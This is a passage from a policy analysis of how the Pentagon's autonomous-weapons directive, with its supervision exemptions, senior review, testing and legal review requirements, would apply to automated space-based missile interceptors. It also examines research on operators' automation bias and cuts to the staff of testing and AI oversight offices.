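An interceptor that turns away when it loses the signal fits the definition of supervision better than one that carries on. A program that preferred the second design could cite another line in the glossary, which explains that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". But that line concerns how much risk of an unintended engagement the department will accept, and it does not change the definition. A compromise would be to require the signal only until the 30-second assessment was complete. This would protect against the crudest errors, but an operator could not stop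 a later one if the link had been lost.

### Many missiles at once

If ten solid-fuel missiles rise together and the computer fires immediately, one operator has 40 seconds after the assessment to decide on all of them, or four seconds per missile. With 300 missiles, the operator would have about an eighth of a second for each. Launches spaced ten seconds apart would help a little, giving the operator ten seconds per missile, but about four assessed missiles would be awaiting a decision at any moment.

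The military could assign an operator to each missile. Ten operators would then each have the full 40 seconds, and even 300 would cost little compared with the interceptors. But they would all depend on the same sensors and software, so a fault that misled one operator would probably mislead the rest.

A single command to stop every interceptor is more promising. The operator would then only have to decide whether an attack was happening at all. A salvo makes that easier in one way, because nobody would mistake 30 rockets rising together for a satellite launch. If the sensors had falsely detected all 30, a person might notice that other instruments showed nothing.

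The operator could not reliably pick out one wrong track among 30 real ones, but missing it would also do less harm. During a real nuclear attack, wasting an interceptor on a decoy or a spent rocket stage would weaken the defense, but that is hardly an "unacceptable" level of damage. The exception would be hitting another country's rocket that happened to launch during the attack.

### How well people supervise fast automation

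Laboratory studies suggest that people often fail to catch a machine's mistakes even with more time than this. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught 33 percent of them when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82 percent when it alternated between high and low.

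Volunteers in the experiment whose only task was to watch the gauges did well in both conditions, which supports giving the interceptors' supervisor no other duties. But the volunteers got regular practice at catching the automation's errors, because even the more reliable version missed about one fault in eight. A supervisor of orbiting interceptors might wait years for a first real error.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, compared students who flew a simulator with and without a computer aid. For events the aid failed to report, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions about 65 percent of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. A Patriot crew made a similar error in 2003, when it trusted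 a wrong classification and shot down a British Tornado.

*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) comes closest to the salvo problem. In the study, 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets. With 16, performance fell significantly on three measures, and the operators understood the situation less well. These missiles were attacking targets on the ground, which is a slower task than stopping an interceptor with 40 seconds left, so one person could probably supervise well under 16 interceptors.

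None of these experiments tested a veto in missile defense. Students in a simulator may be less careful than trained officers, and better displays would presumably help operators. But no laboratory can reproduce the pressure of a possible nuclear attack. The results are a good reason to doubt that an operator would use a veto well, but they cannot show how often operators would fail.

### When supervision would be real

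In the table below, supervision is "real" if an attentive operator would have a fair chance of noticing and stopping a mistake. It is "nominal" if the veto works but the operator has little chance of using it well. The times shown are what remains after a 30-second assessment. Every row except the last assumes a working link and an interceptor that fires immediately.

| Case | Time to veto | Supervision |
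|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel missile | 40 seconds, or up to 160 if the computer waits | Real for technical errors, better if the computer waits |
| One solid-fuel missile | 40 seconds, or up to 65 if the computer waits | Real for technical errors, nominal for judging intent |
| One submarine-launched missile that burns for 100 seconds | About 20 seconds | Nominal |
| Ten solid-fuel missiles, judged one by one | 4 seconds each | Nominal |
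| Any large salvo, with one command to stop everything | 40 seconds | Real for a false alarm |
| Hundreds of missiles, judged one by one | Well under a second each | Impossible |
| Any missile, if the link fails and the interceptor carries on | None | Impossible |

Lamb calculates that a missile launched from a submarine in nearby waters could strike an American city after burning for only 100 seconds. A defense that finished its assessment before firing would leave its interceptors 25 seconds to reach the missile, which Lamb considers impossible in practice. Firing immediately would give them 55 seconds, so the pressure to automate is greatest when an operator has the least chance to veto an engagement. Lamb warns that making decisions in tens of seconds would increase the risk of "accidental escalation to nuclear war".

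Nominal supervision might still be enough for the exemption. The definition covers a weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability" to intervene, so the test is how the weapon is designed. A program office could demonstrate the abort command in a test, show that 40 seconds remained, and call the interceptor supervised. The definition does not set a minimum time or specify how often operators must catch errors.

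The best reply again relies on the glossary's account of failure, which includes "human error" and "faulty human-machine interaction", but it probably sets too strict a test. If the operator must be able to stop the weapon even during failures like these, a stop button is not enough when the display has misled the operator. Patriot would have failed that test in 2003, and it is one of the weapons the exemption's drafters had in mind.

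A more reasonable reading is that operators must be able to use the veto under the conditions the designers expect. An interceptor meant for single launches could meet the definition. One meant for attacks by hundreds of missiles could meet it only if stopping the whole defense at once counts as terminating an engagement, which the definition leaves unclear. An interceptor that continued an engagement after losing its link would not meet the definition on either reading, at least if the designers expected jamming.

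The choice of reading matters little for boost-phase defense of the whole country, which the word "local" already excludes from the exemption. It matters much more for an interceptor that protects a ship or American satellites, because the exemption's other terms are less restrictive in those cases and supervision may be the main condition left to meet. The department could learn much about whether that supervision was real by adding false launches to exercises without warning and counting how many of the resulting engagements operators stopped.

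## The senior review: who approves, what they check and when it applies

A nationwide boost-phase defense whose software picks the targets probably doesn't qualify for any exemption, so the Space Force would have to submit it for senior review twice, once before formal development begins and again before the weapon enters operational use.

### The officials and their advisers

The secretary of the Air Force would submit the interceptor for approval. The request would go to the under secretary for policy through the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz directed in 2023. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

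All three have to approve, so any one of them can stop a weapon. If they turn it down, the Department of Defense's flow chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." The directive sets no deadline for their decision. Michael, who holds the research post, has said publicly that he sees little risk in autonomous missile defense in space, so he would probably approve the program in the development review.

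The 2023 text created the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group to support the officials in both reviews. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, the director of operational test and evaluation, and the Joint Staff. They must be government employees or active-duty service members, so contractors cannot serve. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, says in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* that the group seems useful but much depends on who sits on it. The State Department has no seat, although the most dangerous error possible with an interceptor is destroying another country's rocket.

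### The checklist

The officials must verify seven items in each review. These mostly concern designs and plans in the development review and results in the fielding review.

| Subject | Development review | Fielding review |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design leaves room for it | Equipment, doctrine and training have shown that people can exercise it |
| Time and area | Engagements stay within the limits that commanders and operators intend | No separate item |
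| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Failures and tampering | The design keeps their likelihood and consequences low | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
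| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and the controls are clear |
| Artificial intelligence | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Use of AI will follow those principles |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

Horowitz calls this "a simple checklist" based on rules that already exist. The controls must let operators deactivate the weapon's functions, and the AI principles call for a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but no item expressly requires that an operator be able to stop an individual shot. An interceptor that failed the supervision condition for the exemptions could therefore still pass the review.

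The list also omits strategic consequences, such as whether an orbiting defense would lead China to build more missiles. The officials may still consider these consequences. The working group is supposed to help them weigh "the full range of relevant DoD interests", and the directive does not require them to approve every weapon that meets the seven items.

### Limits of time and area

In the development review, the officials check that a weapon will complete engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intend. According to Human Rights Watch, the earlier policy mentioned only time, and the department added area in 2023.

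The criterion limits the time and area of each engagement, so a weapon that circles the Earth every hour and a half does not necessarily break it. Time is easy to limit in the boost phase, because the engagement has to end before the missile's motors burn out. Area is harder to limit, because an interceptor moving at seven kilometers a second crosses a region 1,000 kilometers wide in less than two and a half minutes. A rule based on the satellite's position would therefore switch its permission to fire on and off all day. A rule based on where the missile launched would make more sense.

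Even then, the collision may happen somewhere else. A missile flying from North Korea to the United States heads north over China and Russia. If the permitted area ended at North Korea's border, the interceptor might have to turn away just before impact. If the area extended further, the three officials would be approving automatic attacks above Chinese and Russian territory.

The criterion does not limit how long the automatic mode may stay on. A drone that hunts for tanks can search only until it runs out of fuel, but an interceptor satellite can wait for years. A commander could leave the automatic mode on for all that time and still meet the criterion, provided that each engagement was short and in the right place. Reviewers could require that permission to use the automatic mode lapse after, say, twelve hours unless a commander renews it.

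A weapon that cannot stay within its limits must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. An interceptor a few seconds from impact only has time to end the engagement. If the officials approve attacks only in the boost phase and a missile's motors stop earlier than the computer predicted, the interceptor would have to turn away from a warhead it might still hit. No commander would want that in a real attack, so the Space Force would probably ask for limits loose enough to prevent it.

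### Risk to non-targets

The weapon's design and planned use must also account for "risks to non-targets", consistent with the intent of commanders and operators. The directive does not define non-targets or set an acceptable level of risk. For an interceptor, non-targets would include rockets carrying satellites or astronauts, spacecraft that debris might hit, and people living where a damaged missile's warhead comes down.

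The reference to intent weakens this check. If a commander ordered the defense to shoot at every rocket not cleared in advance, a satellite launcher whose notice arrived late would arguably be an intended target. A program could therefore meet the criterion by broadening the commander's orders instead of making mistakes less likely, and the three officials would have to notice this and refuse approval.

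Reviewers check that the design minimizes failures that could cause "unintended engagements." In 2012 the directive defined these as force that damaged people or objects operators had not meant to target, but since 2023 it has defined them as force "against" such people or objects. Human Rights Watch fears that the new wording includes attacks on the wrong target but leaves out unintended harm from an attack on the right one. A Pentagon official told the group that the change was meant to broaden the definition.

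The group's fear is only partly justified, because the definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage. Hitting a Chinese satellite launcher by mistake would clearly be an unintended engagement. If an interceptor hit a North Korean missile and the missile's warhead fell on a Russian town, that would count only if the damage exceeded what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

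### Tests under realistic conditions

Before formal development, a program needs plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. The standard has to match the harm an unintended engagement could do, so it should be very high for a weapon that could start a war with China by mistake. But the fielding review requires only that tests "assess" performance, and the directive sets no pass mark.

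Testers could collect some of the evidence cheaply by running the software during real launches, with no connection to an interceptor, and counting how often it would have fired at a satellite launcher. Suppose it made no mistakes in ten years of 300 space launches a year, or 3,000 launches. After *n* trials without an error, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is one in 1,000. At 300 launches a year, an error rate that high would mean a mistaken shot about every three years.

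Testers would need to watch about 90,000 launches without a software error, which would take 300 years, to show with the same confidence that the software would make no more than one mistake in a century. Advance notice from launching countries would remove most launches from the problem. Simulations could supply many more trials, but they contain only the situations their designers thought of.

Testing the whole defense is harder than testing how it assesses a single rocket. The Space Force cannot launch 300 missiles at once to see how the software assigns interceptors, and it cannot fully test a worldwide constellation without putting one in orbit. A few satellites could demonstrate a hit, but the Space Force would have to rely largely on simulation to learn how thousands would behave during a salvo with some links jammed.

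### Rapid reprogramming

Before the weapon is fielded, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. For orbiting interceptors, this is easier if the targeting software runs on the ground, where engineers can replace it in one place. If every satellite carries a copy, engineers may have to update thousands of satellites, and until they finish, some interceptors will still run the old software.

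Relay links between satellites would speed up the work, but they would also be an obvious route for an attack, since anyone who could send a convincing false update could change what the constellation shoots at. The reviewers also have to check protection against tampering, and verifying updates slows them down. Letting operators switch off automatic firing on every satellite at once could reduce this conflict between speed and security by giving engineers more time for the repair.

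### When a prototype reaches a review

The two reviews have different triggers. For a major defense acquisition program (the Pentagon's category for its largest purchases), formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start engineering a weapon for production. For any other program, the Department of Defense counts formal development as beginning after a preliminary design review, an engineering check of the basic design. The design review must be the one that "correlates with the end of the technology maturation and risk reduction phase".

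That definition fits the interceptors badly. Because the twelve companies are working under "other transaction" agreements, their prototypes may never reach a Milestone B or go through the standard phases. Someone would then have to decide which design review "correlates" with the end of a phase the program never formally had. A program office in a hurry could choose a late review or claim that it was still building prototypes.

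The trigger for the fielding review is much firmer. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use or using it operationally, however the department bought it. The definition expressly includes prototyping efforts, but it excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

The ground tests of summer 2026 did not count as fielding, and neither would the orbital demonstration planned for 2028 if it were only a demonstration. But if the prototypes stayed in orbit afterward with fuel left, and a commander could order them to fire in an emergency, they would be available for operational use, whatever the Space Force called them, so an automatic mode would need approval first.

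In 2004 the United States began placing ground-based interceptors in silos in Alaska as a limited defense while flight tests continued. In tests in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to launch. The directive did not yet exist, but under today's definition, a weapon that a commander could use in an emergency would count as fielded even if it were still being tested.

A program might also go through the fielding review alone. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. If the companies delivered finished prototypes, officials might conclude that formal development had never taken place. Only the development review's list includes the items on time and area and on non-targets, so nobody would have an express duty to verify them. The directive's general rules would still require limits on time and area, but three senior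 officials would not have to check those limits.

The timing of the reviews matters because a refusal wastes more money as the constellation grows. If the Space Force spent billions of dollars launching several hundred interceptors for testing before it asked for the fielding review, a refusal by the three officials would leave the interceptors useless in orbit, or at least limited to targets that a person had selected. A refusal before formal development would waste far less money.

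The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would move the review earlier, to before a weapon enters prototyping. That rule would have applied before the interceptor companies started work. But the bill also exempts supervised defenses against time-critical or saturation attacks, even if they aren't local, so an interceptor with a working veto might not need the review at all.

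### Who decides that a weapon is exempt

The directive requires programs to document an exemption, but it does not name the official who decides that a weapon qualifies. The service developing the weapon probably decides first, because it has to submit only the weapons "for which approval is required". A service that wants an interceptor would therefore also be the first to judge whether anyone else needs to approve it.

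Human Rights Watch wants the department to make clear who is responsible for this decision, a point it credits to Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association. Horowitz gave a partial answer in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), where he described the working group as "essentially a clearing house" for people who are unsure whether their weapon needs review. This does little about a program manager who wrongly feels sure that a weapon doesn't need review.

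### When an approved weapon needs another review

A new version of an approved weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Adding midcourse interception to a boost-phase weapon or adding satellites as targets would probably require new reviews, but a small correction to the tracking software probably would not.

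It is harder to decide when software that learns from data needs a new review, because engineers may retrain it often. Before the 2023 revision, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, warned in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that requiring a review for every update or retraining could make an already formidable process impossible to complete. He suggested that reviewers approve the procedures for producing training data and testing updates, and list in advance the new features that would trigger another review.

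The 2023 text does not require this, but it lets the officials do it when they set the scope of an approval. It also gives programs an incentive to ask for the broadest scope they can get. Under a narrow approval, if China deployed unexpected decoys during a confrontation and engineers rewrote the interceptors' software to recognize them, the new version might need both reviews before anyone could use it. Commanders would have to keep the old software or ask for a waiver.

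### The waiver

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may request the waiver. A single official who favored a weapon could therefore request one even if the other two reviewers opposed it.

The directive does not define an urgent military need or limit how long a waiver lasts, though the law now requires the secretary to notify Congress of each one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A waiver removes both reviews and their checklists, but the directive's separate requirements for testing, legal review and a design that allows human judgment still apply.

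An attack that seemed days away would clearly be an urgent need. An official could also argue that falling behind a 2028 schedule was one because an adversary's new missiles had made the delay dangerous, though this would go beyond the ordinary meaning of the term. Human Rights Watch considers the waiver for urgent need a significant loophole and wants the department to limit its use.

### What is known about past reviews

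No weapon is publicly known to have gone through the review in the directive's first decade. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo it. The Congressional Research Service reported the same year that it knew of no weapon that had done so. Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's 2022 article *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had triggered the full process.

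After the 2023 revision, the department stopped answering questions about weapon reviews. Its spokesperson told DefenseScoop that September that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Two months later, Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

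In August 2023, an unnamed Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the department had started the process but that the details were "not unclassified". The expert may have meant that at least one weapon was under review, or that the department was setting up the new procedure. The remark does not show whether anyone approved a weapon. In July 2026, Just Security found no reports that the United States had authorized offensive fully autonomous weapons, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon that it had not deployed them.

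The same silence would presumably apply to Golden Dome, so a lack of announcements would not show that an interceptor had gone unreviewed. Congress may learn more than the public because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary of defense must by law report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

There are several possible explanations for why no weapon went through the review in its first decade. Breaking Defense inferred from the 2019 statement that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. Allen saw the record as perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigor, since nobody had tried to get the signatures. But he also described an Army colonel, responsible for requirements for defenses against drones, who believed in 2021 that policy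 forbade taking people out of the decision, although the directive expressly exempted some of the weapons the colonel was working on. Such misunderstandings could have deterred programs as effectively as a strict review. Since nobody had been through the process, there was no way to tell from the record how strict the officials would be.

### Whether the review restrains or eases development

Klare told Breaking Defense that the 2023 text was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because they can now see which criteria they have to satisfy. He pointed out to Human Rights Watch that the phrase "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the new text and never in the old one, which required measures to "ensure" that weapons were robust. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that "it's not a policy of self-restraint."

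Scharre accepts much of Klare's description but sees the change as an improvement. He told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review without explaining how to start one or whom to contact, and that the new one supplies "the mechanics". Horowitz argues that any weapon should be able to meet the criteria, and that the review can make troops more willing to trust a weapon.

Horowitz, however, regards the review as a real test. He told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that it was hard to imagine weapons run by large language models, the technology behind chatbots, passing it. He also said that the directive is not what keeps people involved in battlefield decisions, because it governs how the department develops and fields weapons, while the law of war and separate policies govern the use of force.

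Human Rights Watch objects more fundamentally that reviewers can approve any weapon. It wants the United States to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control". The first ban would not affect a missile interceptor, but the second might, depending on whether a commander who switches on an automatic mode hours before an attack has meaningful control over the interceptor. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the exemption for local defense against time-critical attacks "may be legitimate", but it does not discuss defense from orbit.

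Klare's argument is more convincing for drones than for orbiting interceptors. A drone maker can fly hundreds of cheap tests, so a clear checklist mostly helps it get approval. The interceptor program would have to show that its software can tell a satellite launcher from a missile, and even ten years of identifying real launches without an error would leave considerable doubt. If the three officials took the testing criterion seriously, it could delay an automatic mode for years. But they decide how much evidence is enough, and the directive does not require them to publish their reasons.

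## Rules that apply whether or not there is a senior review

An interceptor does not need senior review if it qualifies for an exemption or if an operator selects its targets, but the Space Force would still have to design it to allow human judgment, test it thoroughly and submit it for legal review. How well anyone checks that work is less certain, because the Pentagon has cut one of the offices responsible and left another short of staff. Separate orders, not the directive, determine who may fire.

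### What counts as human judgment

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment." Horowitz says this requires "an informed human decision before the use of force" by someone accountable for the result. That explanation sets no limit on how early the decision can be made, and the rule covers commanders as well as operators, so an order to switch on automatic fire can satisfy it even if the order is given hours before the weapon fires.

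In one of Horowitz's harder examples, a future combat drone attacks enemy bombers by itself. A commander has authorized it for a particular mission in an active war zone, and tests have shown that its software recognizes those bombers accurately. He thinks an autonomous tank would need more human oversight and narrower missions than the drone, because it could meet so many different targets. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to reconcile with accountability on a "cleaner" battlefield.

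Space has few bystanders, but satellite launchers complicate identification because they can be mistaken for missiles. The drone's commander also knows that a war is under way and roughly when the mission will end. A commander who left a constellation on automatic through months of peace would have much less information for that decision.

Some officials have promised more than the rule requires. In *An Interview with General Glen D. VanHerck, USAF* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024), VanHerck, then head of US Northern Command, said the military would "never fully automate" its defenses because a person must always be a check on homeland defense. He did see a role for semi-autonomous systems. His assessment does not bind later commanders.

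### How a design could break the rule

An interceptor would clearly break the rule if nobody could turn off its automatic mode, because commanders would have no decision left to make. The plan General Guetlein has described, in which command and control becomes more automated as a threat accelerates, could also break it, though less obviously. A commander's decision to increase the automation can count as human judgment. But if software makes that change after counting a certain number of rockets, the only human decision is the earlier one to let the software determine when to stop requiring human approval. A lawyer might defend that, but it is a stretch to call it an informed decision about using force.

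The Department of Defense also requires controls that clearly indicate which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. In Hawley's account of the 2003 Patriot accident, an officer set off a shot while meaning only to prepare the launchers. Controls that allow this would not meet today's requirement. The technology and data must also be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which could be difficult to achieve with software that learned to recognize missiles from examples.

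Giving an operator only a few seconds to veto each shot would probably not break the rule. The operator's judgment might be worthless, but the commander's earlier decision could make up for it.

### The argument over "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch complains that neither edition of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. This gap is serious for interceptors because "appropriate" judgment could describe both an operator who approves each shot and a commander who enabled automatic fire a month ago.

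The group prefers the word "control", which it says covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The Pentagon deleted several references to control in 2023, and an official told civil society groups that the word had raised questions about how it differed from judgment. The difference matters in orbit, where a commander who enables automatic fire and cannot recall an interceptor hours later has exercised judgment over the shot without controlling it.

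Horowitz replies that the United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because many existing guided weapons would not meet it. He gave Schneider the example of a missile that searches for enemy radar after launch. Nobody supervises it after that, even though the radar it finds might be on the roof of a school. A rule that someone must be able to stop every weapon until impact would outlaw that missile, but one loose enough to permit it would require very little human control over a ship's gun, even though its operator can interrupt it between bursts.

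That is a good argument against setting one level of human judgment for all weapons, but not against setting a level for each kind. The Pentagon has already done this for nuclear weapons by promising to keep a human in the loop. It could do the same for missile defense, or at least require each program to write down which decisions count as the required judgment and who makes them. Testers and lawyers would then have something specific to check.

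### Testing every weapon

Section 3 of the directive requires rigorous, realistic testing of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the department buys them or whether its central testing office oversees them. An interceptor would therefore need this testing even if it were exempt from senior review, and despite the companies' unusual contracts.

The tests must include an adversary who adapts, repeated attempts to hack the system, and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behavior that nobody designed and that arises when parts of a system interact. In a constellation, two satellites might each leave the same missile to the other, or a dozen might all fire at it, even though every satellite's software worked as written. Testing interceptors one at a time would not reveal this.

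Testing also continues after the first full operational test. The department must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, and the testing office can order further tests of each new "operating state". For an interceptor, these states might be safe, shot-by-shot approval, salvo approval and automatic fire. Four states allow up to 12 different switches between them, and a fifth would raise that to 20. At each switch, the system could end up in a mode that its operators do not expect, as happened to the Patriot crews.

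The standard for passing is the weak point, because testers have to confirm that artificial intelligence is robust "according to design requirements", and the program helps write those requirements. A program that never required its software to recognize a particular satellite launcher could pass without showing that the software can recognize it.

### Ending an engagement that exceeds its limits

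A weapon that cannot stay within its limits must end the engagement or get more operator input. Senior reviewers check for this, but the requirement also applies to weapons that do not go through senior review.

This rule differs from the supervision that the exemptions require, because the system has to enforce its own limits even when nobody is supervising it. An interceptor that has lost its communications link cannot receive human input, so it would have to turn away by itself.

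An interceptor could easily carry a clock and a map of where it may attack. A limit such as "only missiles launched from these fields" would be harder for it to apply, because it may never have observed the launch. It would have to rely on the check made by the software that assigned the target. If that software made a mistake and corrected it twenty seconds later, the correction would have to travel over a link that an enemy might be jamming. Testers would need to jam the link themselves to learn how often the interceptor continued its attack anyway.

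### The legal review

The secretary of the Air Force must ensure that lawyers review the interceptor's legality when the department intends to buy or modify it. A software update that added an automatic mode would therefore need legal review even if the interceptor were exempt from senior review.

Treaties would probably not prohibit space-based missile interceptors. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not weapons that destroy missiles by collision. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned space-based missile defenses, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

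The lawyers reviewing the weapon must pay particular attention to the law of war, which requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and avoid disproportionate harm. An interceptor could clearly be used lawfully against a nuclear missile, so it might well pass the legal review even if it could also hit a satellite launcher by mistake. A review conducted years earlier cannot settle whether a particular shot at an unidentified rocket is lawful self-defense, because that depends on the circumstances.

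### The testing office and Golden Dome

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the main independent check on testing. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. It sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons. For the largest programs and any others on its oversight list, it also approves test plans and judges the results.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep staff cuts and ended the office's contractor support. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The civilian posts listed in the report total 89 in May 2025, 30 that June and 45 in January 2026. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) cites a higher GAO figure of 126 before the cuts. The group for space and strategic weapons, which would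 presumably oversee the interceptors' tests, fell from 14 posts to 3, then rose to 9.

Golden Dome may have been one reason for the cuts. Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's acting director, Raymond O'Toole, had told senior leaders he planned to put the program on the oversight list. Officials worried that this would slow Golden Dome and raise its cost, and took their concerns to the White House. One source said the office heard that the program "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump".

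The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told CNN that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome". Hegseth was less categorical at a Senate hearing that June. Global Defence Technology's *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E* quotes him as saying that the concerns "were not specific to Golden Dome", which could mean that Golden Dome was one of several. The Defense News sources described years of friction between the office and the armed services, and said Golden Dome was the final provocation. Their account is plausible, but they are anonymous and the Pentagon disputes it.

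The damage to oversight is better documented. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, reports that the dropped programs included several space and missile defense efforts that could be linked to Golden Dome. GAO found that the remaining staff had taken on more programs, sometimes in fields they did not know well, and warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". The staff also had trouble finding secure places to do classified work, a particular problem for overseeing a program as secretive as Golden Dome.

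The office might not oversee the interceptors even if it were fully staffed. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's formal mandate doesn't cover a fast-track purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 programs using that route. GAO said the armed services might be using it and other rapid prototyping efforts to avoid operational testing. The interceptor agreements are worth up to $3.2 billion, about six times the research spending that normally brings a major program under the office's oversight. But they are prototype agreements, so the office may have to choose to oversee them.

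Golden Dome's managers are running tests of their own. Lieutenant General Gibson told DefenseScoop that the next ones would be "bigger and more complex" and that the program wanted to find out where the system fails. These tests should be useful, but managers who have promised a capability by 2028 have a strong reason to interpret the results favorably. Warren's office says the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, so the public may also learn less than it once did.

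### The office for responsible AI

The directive also requires the staff of the department's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer to write guidance on testing AI in autonomous weapons and to help turn the department's broad AI principles into "concrete, testable requirements".

GAO found in October 2026 that, as of February, the Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled only three of the ten posts authorized for its responsible-AI work (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because staff had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

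A change in the chain of command may matter as much as the vacancies. The AI chief used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that in August 2025 the department moved the AI chief's office into the organization run by the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary, Emil Michael, also oversees standards for developmental testing and sees little risk in autonomous missile defense in space. An AI official who found a problem with the interceptors' software would now work for one of the people most inclined to approve the interceptors.

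The armed services do most of the work for both offices, so the duties would remain even if the offices were eliminated, but the independent check on that work would be weaker.

| Duty | Who carries it out | What the two offices add | Dependence on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design for human judgment | Space Force | Guidance on AI | Low |
| Initial operational tests | Space Force | Standards, and an independent verdict if the testing office oversees the program | Low for holding tests, high for trusting the results |
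| Tests after software changes | Space Force | Orders for data collection and further tests | High |
| Ending engagements that exceed limits | Space Force | Independent evidence that the function works | Moderate |
| Robust AI | Space Force | Testable requirements and guidance | Moderate |
| Legal review | Military lawyers, with the Pentagon's general counsel | Technical evidence | Low |

### Who can order a shot today

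Military forces still need authority to use a weapon that meets all these requirements. Rules of engagement are orders on when they may use force, and engagement authority is a commander's power to order an attack on a target. The directive requires people who use autonomous weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement, but it does not set those rules.

The US now defends its territory against intercontinental missiles with interceptors in silos in Alaska and California. In Breaking Defense's *Here's how the soldiers assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles* (2022), two Army commanders explain how crews operate them. Five soldiers in Colorado and five in Alaska are on duty at all times, and either crew can take over if the other's site fails. Each crew's director analyzes the situation and communicates with a "weapons release authority". The crew then follows Northern Command's "shot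 doctrine", its instructions for using the interceptors.

The two officers did not identify the weapons release authority, but it is probably either the head of Northern Command or a higher authority acting through that commander. VanHerck described himself as responsible for U.S. ballistic missile defense in Breaking Defense's *After confusion, Gen. VanHerck says he has the conn* (2023). U.S. Northern Command took over the units that operate the interceptors in October 2023. These accounts do not include the exact terms of the delegation.

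An attack assessment also comes before a shot. The U.S. Army's *Army Global Missile Defense Operations* (2023) defines this as an evaluation of whether a missile's trajectory threatens the United States, and says commanders use a positive assessment to direct the defense. That works well for interceptors that strike in midcourse, when a warhead's path is predictable, but a boost-phase defense would have to act on a much rougher assessment.

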